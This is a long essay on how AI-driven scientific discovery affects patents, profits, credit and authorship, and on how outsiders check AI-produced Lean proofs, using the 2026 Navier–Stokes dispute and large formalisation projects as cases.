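Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect ideas to become abundant. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), they argue that the cost of producing another hypothesis is heading towards zero while the cost of a physical test is not. In drug development, the inflation-adjusted cost per approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. This pattern is known as Eroom's law, after Moore's law of ever-cheaper computing, with "Moore" spelled backwards. One widely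 cited estimate puts the total at $2.6 billion per drug, including the cost of tying up the money for years.

Better AI could even make trials harder to run. A drug tailored to a rare genetic type can only be tested on people who have it, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that dividing patients into smaller groups makes each trial slower to fill. AI companies can't increase the limited number of volunteers.

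It could, however, buy laboratories or fund trials itself. Its profit would then reflect the money and risk it put into testing, and much of that profit would be the normal return that Nordhaus leaves out. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl also expect human judgement to remain scarce for about ten years, which would give experienced scientists some bargaining power. They assume this rather than show it, and the 2026 results in mathematics already cast doubt on it in that field.

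### Who owns a result

AI companies' standard contracts leave discoveries with the customer. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's terms of use provided that, between the company and the user, the user owned the output, and they transferred to the user any rights OpenAI might have in it. Anthropic's commercial terms did the same for its customers. In its terms for developers who build on Gemini, Google agreed not to claim ownership of what the model generated. A chemist who found a useful molecule with any of these models owed the company only the usual fees.

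These promises have limits. A company can only transfer rights that exist, and another user who asks a similar question may get a similar answer. OpenAI and Anthropic also barred customers from using output to develop competing models, which matters for AI research, where the most valuable discovery might be a better way to train a model.

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for about 20 years, and in the United States only a human being can be the inventor. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, filed two patent applications that named his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal*, the federal appeals court for patent cases ruled against him in August 2022 because the patent statute calls an inventor an "individual", which the judges read as a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. The appeals court expressly left open whether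 people can patent an invention they made with an AI system's help.

In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance that allowed patents on AI-assisted inventions if at least one person had contributed significantly, as judged by a test that courts use for human co-inventors. The office replaced this guidance in November 2025. Under the new version, an AI system is a tool, like laboratory equipment, and a person must have conceived the invention. In patent law, conception has long meant forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention in one's mind.

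A chemist who sketches a molecule and asks a model to improve one part of it should pass this test easily. The test is much harder to apply to a run like OpenAI's on Navier–Stokes, where thousands of agents worked for days. If such a run returned a molecule that nobody had imagined, it is unclear whether reading and understanding the answer would count as conceiving the molecule. The patent office normally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, so many doubtful patents could get through. A competitor could still challenge one in court later, when serious money was at stake.

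If no human conceived the invention, nobody can hold a valid US patent on it, and anyone who learns about it may use it. An AI company that publishes such an invention therefore captures less of the money from it, which gives the company a reason not to publish. Drug makers have some protection that doesn't depend on who invented the drug. After a drug is approved, US law stops rivals from relying on the original maker's trial data, usually for five years for a conventional drug and twelve for a biological one. This exclusivity goes to whoever got the drug approved, which again favours the company that paid for the trials.

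American courts do not allow patents on mathematical truths or laws of nature, so engineers can use a theorem without paying whoever proved it. At public prices, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would have cost more than six times the prize money, so the prize alone would not have justified the expense. The company can still gain from publicity, new customers and practice in running large groups of agents.

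AI can find and check a mathematical result without a laboratory, but nobody can own the result. Companies can own results in medicine, but they have to pay for years of trials first. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI to advance fastest in fields where a computer can check the results, and these may be the fields where patents help AI companies least.

Companies can get round this problem by keeping discoveries secret, which works best for those they can use internally. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves computer programs, found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers. When Google announced this in May 2025, it had been using the rule for over a year and recovering an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity. Google kept nearly all of the direct saving without needing a patent or a customer. Chip design, software and financial trading offer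 similar opportunities. If AI raises the share of the gains that companies capture, it will probably do so first in fields like these, and outsiders may not hear about it.

### Fees tied to results

OpenAI has said it would like to share in the value its models help create, beyond charging per token. In January 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that new business models would emerge as AI moved into drug discovery, energy and other research. She mentioned licensing, agreements based on intellectual property and prices that depend on outcomes. Her statement described where the business might go and didn't change OpenAI's ordinary terms. The company would need a separate agreement with any customer whose discoveries it wanted to share in.

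A small biotechnology firm with no cash might happily promise 5% of future sales in return for a large amount of computing now, because it would owe nothing if the project failed. A rich drug company would be more likely to pay the normal price and keep all the revenue from its sales, unless OpenAI had a model that no rival could match. Competition therefore limits these fees just as it limits ordinary prices.

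A drug's sales also limit what a royalty can bring in. Suppose a new drug is worth $100 billion to patients over its lifetime, and its maker sells $20 billion of it. An AI company with a 10% royalty would get $2 billion, which is 2% of the drug's value and close to Nordhaus's historical average. To capture 20% of that value, it would need the maker's entire revenue, leaving nothing for factories or trials. A company that only helps with design therefore couldn't plausibly capture 20%. To do so, it would have to take on most of the drug company's job and charge patients more of what the drug is worth to them.

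### AlphaFold and Isomorphic Labs

Google's work on proteins is the best real case, because the company has tried both giving its discoveries away and selling them. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment could take years. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment. Google DeepMind published the method and code in July 2021. It also opened a free database of predicted structures with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public research centre.

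The database's licence lets anyone use the predictions for any purpose, including commercial ones, as long as they credit the source. A drug company can therefore design a medicine around a predicted structure and pay Google nothing. Google did gain a great deal of prestige, including from the share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry awarded to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper.

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published in May 2024, was more useful for designing drugs. It predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including the small ones that make up most medicines. This time the companies withheld the code. Scientists could use a free website for non-commercial work, but it would not show how a protein binds to a user's own new drug candidate, and at first it allowed only ten predictions a day. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter protesting to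 the journal Nature, which had published the paper without the code its policies normally require.

Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code in November 2024. Academics could apply for the trained parameters, but only for non-commercial use. By then other groups had rebuilt much of the system from the published description. Chai Discovery, a start-up, had released a similar model in September, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November under a licence that allows commercial use. The restrictions had given Isomorphic Labs exclusive commercial use of this kind of model for only about half a year. Its advantage eroded faster than the 20% a year by which Nordhaus expected an innovator's share to shrink, although the copies may not have matched everything Isomorphic could do in private.

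Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021, as a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet, to turn this research into medicines. It announced its first two large deals in January 2024. The American drug maker Eli Lilly agreed to pay $45 million up front and as much as $1.7 billion more if the work reached set milestones. The Swiss drug maker Novartis agreed to pay $37.5 million up front and up to $1.2 billion later. Isomorphic would also receive royalties on any drugs that reached the market.

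Isomorphic's deals were reported as worth nearly $3 billion, but only $82.5 million, less than 3%, was guaranteed. The rest depends on molecules that work in people, and about nine in ten drug candidates that enter clinical trials fail. The drug makers, who have the trial networks and the experience with regulators, also keep most of the revenue from any success. We would expect this from the argument about bottlenecks. Isomorphic had perhaps the best design tools in the world and still agreed to be paid mainly for results, with its partners in charge of the expensive later stages.

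Isomorphic's position has strengthened since then. Novartis extended its agreement in February 2025 to cover up to three more research programmes, which suggests it was pleased with the work so far. A month later, Isomorphic raised $600 million from outside investors and Alphabet, partly to develop its own drugs. A company that takes its own drug through trials can keep all of the profit but also bears all of the losses. In January 2026, Isomorphic added a partnership with Johnson & Johnson.

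Isomorphic has also become more secretive. In February 2026 it described a new drug-design system that it said was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test. It published the results, but neither the code nor enough detail for others to rebuild the system. Google's protein research went from an open database to a restricted model that others soon copied, and then to a system that only Isomorphic and its partners can use. In terms of the simplified model, the company is trying to make its share shrink more slowly.

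None of this yet shows that Isomorphic is capturing a larger share of the money, because at the start of 2026 it had no drug on the market or in clinical trials. Hassabis had hoped the first trials would begin in 2025, but in January 2026 he expected them by the end of that year. Trials usually take most of a decade, so any royalties are unlikely to arrive before the 2030s. By then Lilly and Novartis may be able to choose among several suppliers of equally good designs.

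## Who gets the credit and chooses the problems?

Most scientists will never earn a royalty, but credit from colleagues for being the first to discover something helps them get jobs, students, grants and prizes. AI companies want credit too, because a famous result attracts customers and investors. According to the news report *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches*, OpenAI announced one mathematical result on the day the press reported its plans to sell shares to the public.

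Whoever directs the strongest models decides which questions get answered first, and questions that don't interest those people may wait for years.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The method at the centre of the Navier–Stokes dispute came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who were on neither side. They had spent several years constructing fluids that "blow up", meaning their speed becomes infinite within a finite time. They let an outside force act on the fluid, as a spoon does on a cup of tea. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, sums up the problem as N(u) = f, where u is the flow, N the equation of motion and f the force. The method builds the flow in stages. Each stage adds a finer ripple near the moment of blow-up, chosen so that the force needs only a tiny adjustment. If all goes well,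 the ripples add up to an infinite speed while the force stays smooth, with no jumps or spikes.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used this method in a private collaboration, with a lot of help from AI models. By 15 August 2026 they had found a blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. They had not published it by 1 September, when OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems.

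According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company next set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem, a few other important ones and some easier ones. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had found a blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. The agents had a proof by 5 September, and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

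Buckmaster spoke to OpenAI staff on 6 September, including Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics research. By Buckmaster's account, they made two proposals. One was for the two sides to publish a day apart. The other was for Buckmaster alone to write up the Navier–Stokes result, acknowledging that OpenAI's model had found it. Buckmaster also alleges that Bubeck twice pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck answered, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster turned down both proposals, and he and Alpöge released their unfinished papers shortly before OpenAI's announcement on 8 September.

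Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* gives Buckmaster's two reasons for suspicion. Almost nobody else he knew of was using a smooth force, so he found it odd that OpenAI's proof did. He had also put drafts of the work into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. He asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them and says he got no answer. He stressed that he was not accusing anyone, since he did not know what the model had done, and called for an independent investigation.

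Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had heard about the pair's work, and wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too." OpenAI maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was public, and that it offered a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority. The company thought it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but could not rule it out.

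The smooth force is weak evidence of copying, because two of the official prize problem's four versions allow a force, and OpenAI assigned separate groups of agents to prove or disprove the different versions. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had also published their method, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The question about training data is harder to answer, because OpenAI had been training the new model since 28 August, about two weeks after the pair's breakthrough, and outsiders can't inspect the company's training records. Nobody disputes that OpenAI began because of a rumour.

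Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on 20 November that Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations without any force, a stronger result than OpenAI's September proof, which left that case open. The two mathematicians first used a computer to find an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved blow-up for the unforced Euler equations. OpenAI had reported its own unforced Euler result in September, so the three mathematicians' claim to credit rests partly on having written a proof that people can follow. Both November proofs have Lean versions, although Tao thinks the Navier–Stokes paper still needs a proper write-up.

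Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. But OpenAI's model got most of the headlines in September, though the company does not intend to claim the $1 million prize.

### Secrecy

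Responding to the dispute in a post quoted by Live Science, Tao wrote that "even the rumor of someone working on a massive problem" can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. This gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves, which he fears would "reverse centuries of traditions of open science".

Until recently, stealing an idea in mathematics took a lot of work. In *Mathematicians need to act*, tasmin says that a human rival who heard the proof strategy for a current project would need three to six months to work it out and write some 70 pages, and that colleagues would think it bad form. But tasmin guesses that a frontier model could do the same job for about $200.

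Suppose that describing an idea at a seminar would save a researcher a month's work, but that five months' work would be wasted if a rival published first. The talk is worth giving only if the chance of that is below one in five. The chance was comfortably lower when a rival needed half a year to develop the idea, but it rises if anyone in the audience can give the idea to an AI model the same evening.

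Tao also doubts that a solution obtained this way is worth much. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) reproduces his posts from 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, in which he imagined a company solving Navier–Stokes through an enormous private search and announcing only the answer. The problem would be "technically solved", but mathematics would gain almost nothing. OpenAI disclosed more than that, publishing a written proof and an outline of how the agents had found it.

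András Juhász of Oxford argues for welcoming such proofs in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He says he fears for mathematicians' jobs, including his own, but thinks research should enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether humans or AI systems make the discoveries. He sees no point in keeping problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. On this view, OpenAI's theorem is a gain even if the company behaved badly, because anyone can now use it and study the proof.

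Juhász is right about the theorem, but this doesn't answer Tao's worry about the ideas that future theorems will need. Both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on published work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. If the pair had kept their method secret until they could finish the problem themselves, neither team could have built on it.

The evidence of harm is so far mostly anecdotal. Buckmaster and Alpöge still proved a stronger theorem about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, but the announcement made them publish too early. Tao reports that they were still rewriting what they called "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics". It is unknown whether mathematicians in general have begun to share less.

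### The two declarations

Mathematicians had started to organise before this. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) describes a week-long meeting of 60 people in Leiden in September 2025 on the mechanisation of mathematics. Sixteen of them then drafted the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which they released on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,100 mathematicians had signed it by 11 June.

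The drafters ask individual mathematicians, mathematical societies, policymakers and the AI industry to protect the independence and integrity of mathematics, and they want authorship to remain human. They warn that, with university budgets under pressure, researchers may feel they have to work with companies on "asymmetric terms". They also fear that questions suited to AI will take priority over others.

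The second declaration came three days after OpenAI's announcement. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 Fields medallists argue that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. Solving such a problem used to be a sure sign of a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the idea until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies will mass-produce true-or-false answers without this process, and will rush out announcements without properly crediting earlier work.

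The medallists ask mathematicians, AI companies and society to deal with these problems urgently, but they propose no rules and make no specific demands. They say the outcome will depend largely on the people who control the technology. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao, a signatory, had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only a few months earlier.

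Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, did not sign and explained why in a post on 17 September. He had already written about how AI might affect mathematical careers. According to tasmin, Gowers shares the worry that AI will raise the standard for publishable work beyond beginners' reach, since models now do well on the modest problems that doctoral students learn from. But he points out that the new standard might be to prove something with a model's help that the model can't prove alone, which a beginner could find easier than meeting the old standard.

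M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, makes a sharper criticism in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agrees that mathematics is about understanding. But universities have judged young researchers by their publication lists for decades, so he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing what universities reward. He also sees no reason to have expected companies to share mathematicians' goals. More than 7,200 people had signed "A Severe Misalignment" by 16 September, but Doğan thinks the medallists wasted a chance to push for change in their own institutions.

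Doğan's criticism is fair, since Fields medallists have influence over hiring and could have suggested how to use it. But it doesn't excuse the companies, because even if universities stopped counting papers, a company could still act on a rumour and set 10,000 agents to work on somebody's unfinished project.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose the kind of reform Doğan wanted. They expect mathematics to move away from an "ownership culture" based on priority and publication records. Departments would rely less on papers alone and more on talks, discussions, oral examinations and collaborative work. This would make it harder for candidates to pass off a model's ideas as their own. It could also disadvantage outsiders, who can send a paper to a journal but need an invitation to give a talk.

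### Whose name goes on the paper

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) points out that the technical paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author. When the blog named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Bubeck objected that the whole company had contributed and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process.

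The Leiden signatories reserve authorship for humans. Computational Complexity notes that most publishers agree, because an AI tool can't take responsibility for a paper.

Michael Harris of Columbia, one of the Leiden drafters, accepts in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* that this is a political position and doesn't follow from a universal definition of an author. Some mathematicians refused to sign because they think an AI system that produces a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. OpenAI has said that a technology company can't settle these questions alone.

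Each policy gives somebody credit that is hard to justify. Suppose a student types in a famous problem and a model returns a complete proof. Under the Leiden rule, only the student could be the author, despite contributing almost nothing. If the model is the author, the paper also advertises its developer's product. If the company is the author, its engineers share the credit, but a young employee who spent months on the work has no paper in their own name to show another employer.

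Earlier contributors can also miss out on credit under all three policies. One of OpenAI's ten results in August was a proof that nonsofic groups, a kind of infinite group, exist. tasmin complains that press reports played down how heavily the proof relied on work by Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun. Thom and Kun would not have been authors under any of these policies, although a careful write-up would have made their contribution clear.

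### What AI does for careers and topics

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect of AI on scientists' careers by analysing 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether its authors had used AI, and the model's labels mostly agreed with those of human experts. About 311,000 papers, or 0.75% of the total, had used AI.

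Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for the rest. AI projects had places for about two junior scientists per team, compared with nearly three on other projects. AI may therefore help junior scientists who join a team, but reduce the number of places open to them.

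Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by turning each paper into a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared how widely random batches of AI papers and other papers were spread. The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range and led to 22% less engagement among the scientists who followed up on them. The researchers conclude that AI helps individual scientists but draws science as a whole towards subjects with plenty of data.

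The study can't show that AI caused the career gains. Prolific scientists are more likely to use AI in at least one paper because they write more. If 1% of papers used AI at random, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 26% chance of having used it at least once, compared with 3% for a scientist with three. The gains remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes a real effect more plausible. But ambitious or well-funded scientists may still take up AI sooner, and their ambition or funding could explain part of their success.

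The narrowing is also easy to exaggerate. AI papers covered a narrower range of topics than other papers, but they made up less than 1% of the total, so science as a whole can't have narrowed by close to 4.63%. Some of the difference may also come from shared vocabulary, since papers that all mention neural networks will look alike even when their subjects differ. Most of the evidence predates large language models. Results for these newer systems looked similar, but the authors call them preliminary.

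*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to show that a popular AI system could narrow research even if its owner didn't want it to. It models a scientific problem as a series of yes-or-no decisions, such as which animal to test a drug on, where the value of each decision can depend on several others. Simulated scientists explore by themselves, copy successful colleagues or ask an AI system for advice. When the system gave everyone the same advice, they usually settled too early on similar solutions and did worse in the long run. Such advice helped only if the scientists used it in moderation and the part of the problem it covered was largely separate from the rest. Advice tailored to each scientist's situation helped in a much wider range of conditions. The model leaves out money and careers.

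Jian Gao and Dashun Wang of Northwestern University studied how the benefits of AI differ between scientific fields. Kellogg Insight's *AI Is Revolutionizing Science. Are Scientists Ready?* (2024) describes their search of nearly 75 million titles and abstracts from 1960 to 2019 for phrases associated with AI methods. Papers that used these phrases were about twice as likely to be among the most cited 5% in their field and year. Gao and Wang also compared the tasks scientists in each field carry out, such as identifying a gene, with tasks that AI papers and patents describe.

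They found potential benefits in nearly every discipline, but smaller ones in disciplines with more women and researchers from under-represented minorities. Sociology's current benefit was about half that of physics. Scientists from under-represented groups also got a smaller boost in citations when they used AI. The data end in 2019, when using AI usually meant programming or working with someone who could. Chatbots may since have narrowed the gap for sociologists, who work with a lot of text, but the recent data on coding agents still show a large gap between men and women.

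An experiment could separate the effect of AI from the qualities of the people who choose to use it. Economists thought they had such an experiment until MIT disavowed it in May 2025. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, had released a paper in November 2024 about 1,018 scientists in an American company's materials laboratory, where randomly chosen teams had supposedly received an AI tool before the others. According to the paper, the tool nearly doubled the output of the best scientists and did little for the bottom third. MIT said it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It gave no details, citing student privacy.

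There is no good reason to believe that the paper's figures describe real scientists, so readers can't allow for its faults as they often can when a study's method is weak. The paper shouldn't count even as weak evidence that AI favours the best scientists. MIT's statement doesn't show the opposite, so the question remains open.

### How sponsors could steer research

In *The Industrialization of Research*, Emmanuel Jeannot (2026), a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, argues that AI could give sponsors more control over which questions scientists ask. Jeannot compares the change to the move from craft workshops, where the skilled worker decides what to make, to factories, where the owner does. Science has always had funding agencies and fashions, but thousands of researchers could still follow their own curiosity. Jeannot points out that no one had planned the discovery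 of penicillin.

His main example is the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which involves 17 national laboratories and companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI. It covers energy, materials, biology and physics relevant to defence, but not climate science. Jeannot believes the omission was deliberate, because the current administration has cut back climate research. Even without a ban, if scientists inside the programme can work several times faster, those outside it will publish less and find it harder to win their next grant. A later government could change the priorities, but it would inherit computers and laboratories built for the old ones.

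This argument is plausible, but it is based mainly on one programme that has only just begun. Governments also steered science long before AI, such as through military and space research. Hao and colleagues provide some evidence against Jeannot. They found that funding priorities had almost nothing to do with which topics attracted AI research, while the amount of available data mattered a great deal. But sponsors can pay for data too. AlphaFold, for example, learned from protein structures that scientists had collected over decades, largely with public money.

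AI companies steer research more directly when they run their own models. OpenAI chose the Millennium problems because it wanted to test a new model and had heard a rumour, and it moved agents off the other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising. This is a sensible way to get a result first, but the choice is weak evidence of which theorem mathematicians or engineers most needed. Harris argues in Boston Review that the industry values mathematics mainly as a test of reasoning in its pursuit of more general AI, and has no commercial use for the understanding that mathematicians want.

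Harris also calculates that the combined market value of companies working on AI for mathematics could pay for 200 doctoral students every year for 500 years. The United States lost 200 doctoral places in mathematics this year through budget cuts. Market value is not cash, so the comparison exaggerates how many students these companies could fund. But it suggests why a young mathematician might agree to work on a problem chosen by a company.

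Sponsors control some fields more than others. Climate scientists have decades of satellite and weather records, which, judging by Hao and colleagues' evidence, should attract AI research even without the Genesis Mission. A field with neither a rich sponsor nor much data, such as soil ecology in poor countries, is much less likely to attract it.

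## Can outsiders check an AI's result without trusting its maker?

Outsiders can sometimes check what a company's model produced without using the model. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the important points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. In earlier work on the problem, an unreleased Anthropic model showed that at least 67.2% of them do, up from the previous record of 41.6%. Anthropic released the result with a formal proof, written in a language that lets a small computer program check each step. Two outside experts also examined the paper, and neither check relied on Anthropic's opinion of its model.

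### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the usual language for formal proofs. According to Computational Complexity, Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct.

One of the simplest examples in de Moura's *Lean* is the claim that 3 is odd. A whole number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, so the claim is written formally as "there is a k for which 3 = 2k + 1". The proof is a value of k and a calculation of 2k + 1. Lean accepts a proof that uses k = 1, because the calculation gives 3, and rejects one that uses k = 2, because it gives 5.

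A serious proof has far more steps than anyone would want to type, so its author writes commands called tactics, which do things like simplify an equation or split a problem into cases. Lean expands these into a proof term, a complete record in which every step rests on a definition, an axiom or an earlier result. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows by fixed rules. The kernel does nothing else, according to Lean's manual, so a bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass.

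It therefore doesn't matter who wrote the tactics, or how. In *Type Checking in Lean 4*, ammkrn explains that even an arbitrarily complex tactic needs no trust, because it still has to produce a record that the kernel accepts. The same applies to an AI model that writes proofs.

### What an outsider still has to trust

An outsider must still trust the checker, the axioms, the definitions, and the match between the formal statement and the claim in words, any of which can be wrong.

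On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous mathematics problem. The proof was bogus, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a missing check. Week-old copies of nanoda, a second checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers say they pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug (quoted in skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). Six days earlier, they had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Fooling both checkers took two separate bugs, so running several up-to-date checkers is still good protection.

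Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most Lean mathematics uses only three, which experts consider harmless. But an author can add more, and the developers warn in Lean's manual that Lean can't check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest.

In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits used this weakness to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. Its researchers had found a text function that should return empty text according to Lean's definition, but returned non-empty text when run as compiled code. This gave them a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Lean's editor showed its usual blue check marks, but the proof relied on an extra axiom, which in effect says that the compiled code is right. A one-line command that lists a proof's axioms reveals it.

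A formal statement can mean something different from the English sentence it resembles because of how its terms are defined. Lean, for example, defines any number divided by zero as zero. Take the claim that a car can make a 100-mile journey at an average speed of zero. Average speed is distance divided by time, so in Lean the claim might be written as "there is a number t for which 100 ÷ t = 0". Lean accepts t = 0 as a proof, which is correct under its definition of division, even though the English claim is false. To capture the English meaning, the author would have to add that t is greater than zero, and then there would be no proof.

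The convention is deliberate because it lets mathematicians use the rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c without first proving that c isn't zero, since both sides are zero if it is. The proofs remain valid, but people may misread some statements. Jireh Loreaux, writing in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users, thinks the convention is worth that risk.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a less dangerous example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. An author might state this for all "natural numbers", which include zero in Lean. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so any attempt to prove it would fail and somebody would notice. The claim about the car is more dangerous because the faulty statement has a proof.

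Sometimes the formal statement doesn't express the paper's main claim. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but readers could easily assume that a paper with Lean code has a fully checked result.

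In Lean's manual, its developers recommend a stricter procedure for proofs that might be dishonest, including unreviewed AI proofs. The outsider writes the statement in a separate file, using only definitions they trust. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, where it can't tamper with the rest of the computer. The tool checks that the proof's statement matches the outsider's exactly, including every definition, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. On its strictest setting, it also runs several independently written kernels. The procedure still assumes that no bug affects all the kernels at once and that the outsider wrote down the right statement.

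### Two very large proofs

Buzzard had been leading a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, and expected it to take years. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalised the theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and 13 million lines of code. Anthropic says the agents wrote about six billion tokens. That many tokens would cost about $300,000 at the public price of OpenAI's Astra.

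Anthropic ran comparator and nanoda on the finished proof and put the files online. A full rebuild takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory when he tried it, so Anthropic gave him access to a bigger one. An outsider who didn't want to use Anthropic's machine could rent a similar one for perhaps $5 to $10 an hour, or about $30 to $60 for the whole check. When Andrew Wiles presented the original proof in 1993, several mathematicians spent two months checking it before one of them found a serious gap.

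The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem is that each of them belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the start-up's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to put the whole proof into Lean. The result has 43.1 million lines and 2.05 million declarations (definitions, theorems and the like), according to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Before AI could help, 15 people took six years to formalise one part of the proof, the Feit–Thompson theorem,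 according to 韩's Chinese news report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (2026).

Axiom found 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments and many minor ones, such as misprints. The most serious one affected the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) traces it to a claim in a 1986 proof that fails for one group, PSL₂(49). Axiom repaired the gap with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. The mistake had been in print for 40 years, which is a good argument for machine checking.

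The statement is the hard part for outsiders to check. Stating Fermat's theorem takes only powers and addition, but stating the classification requires defining every group on the list. The definitions take up about 5,600 lines in Tau Ceti, an open-source library that AI systems write under human direction. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the 26 exceptions. Even at 100 lines an hour, an expert would need about 56 hours to read all 5,600 lines.

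Buzzard writes on Xena that by far the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition had described the wrong group, the right one would have been missing from the list, and the theorem would have been false. But the proof is weaker evidence against an overly broad definition, since a longer list makes it easier to show that nothing is missing.

### Does it matter that nobody can read them?

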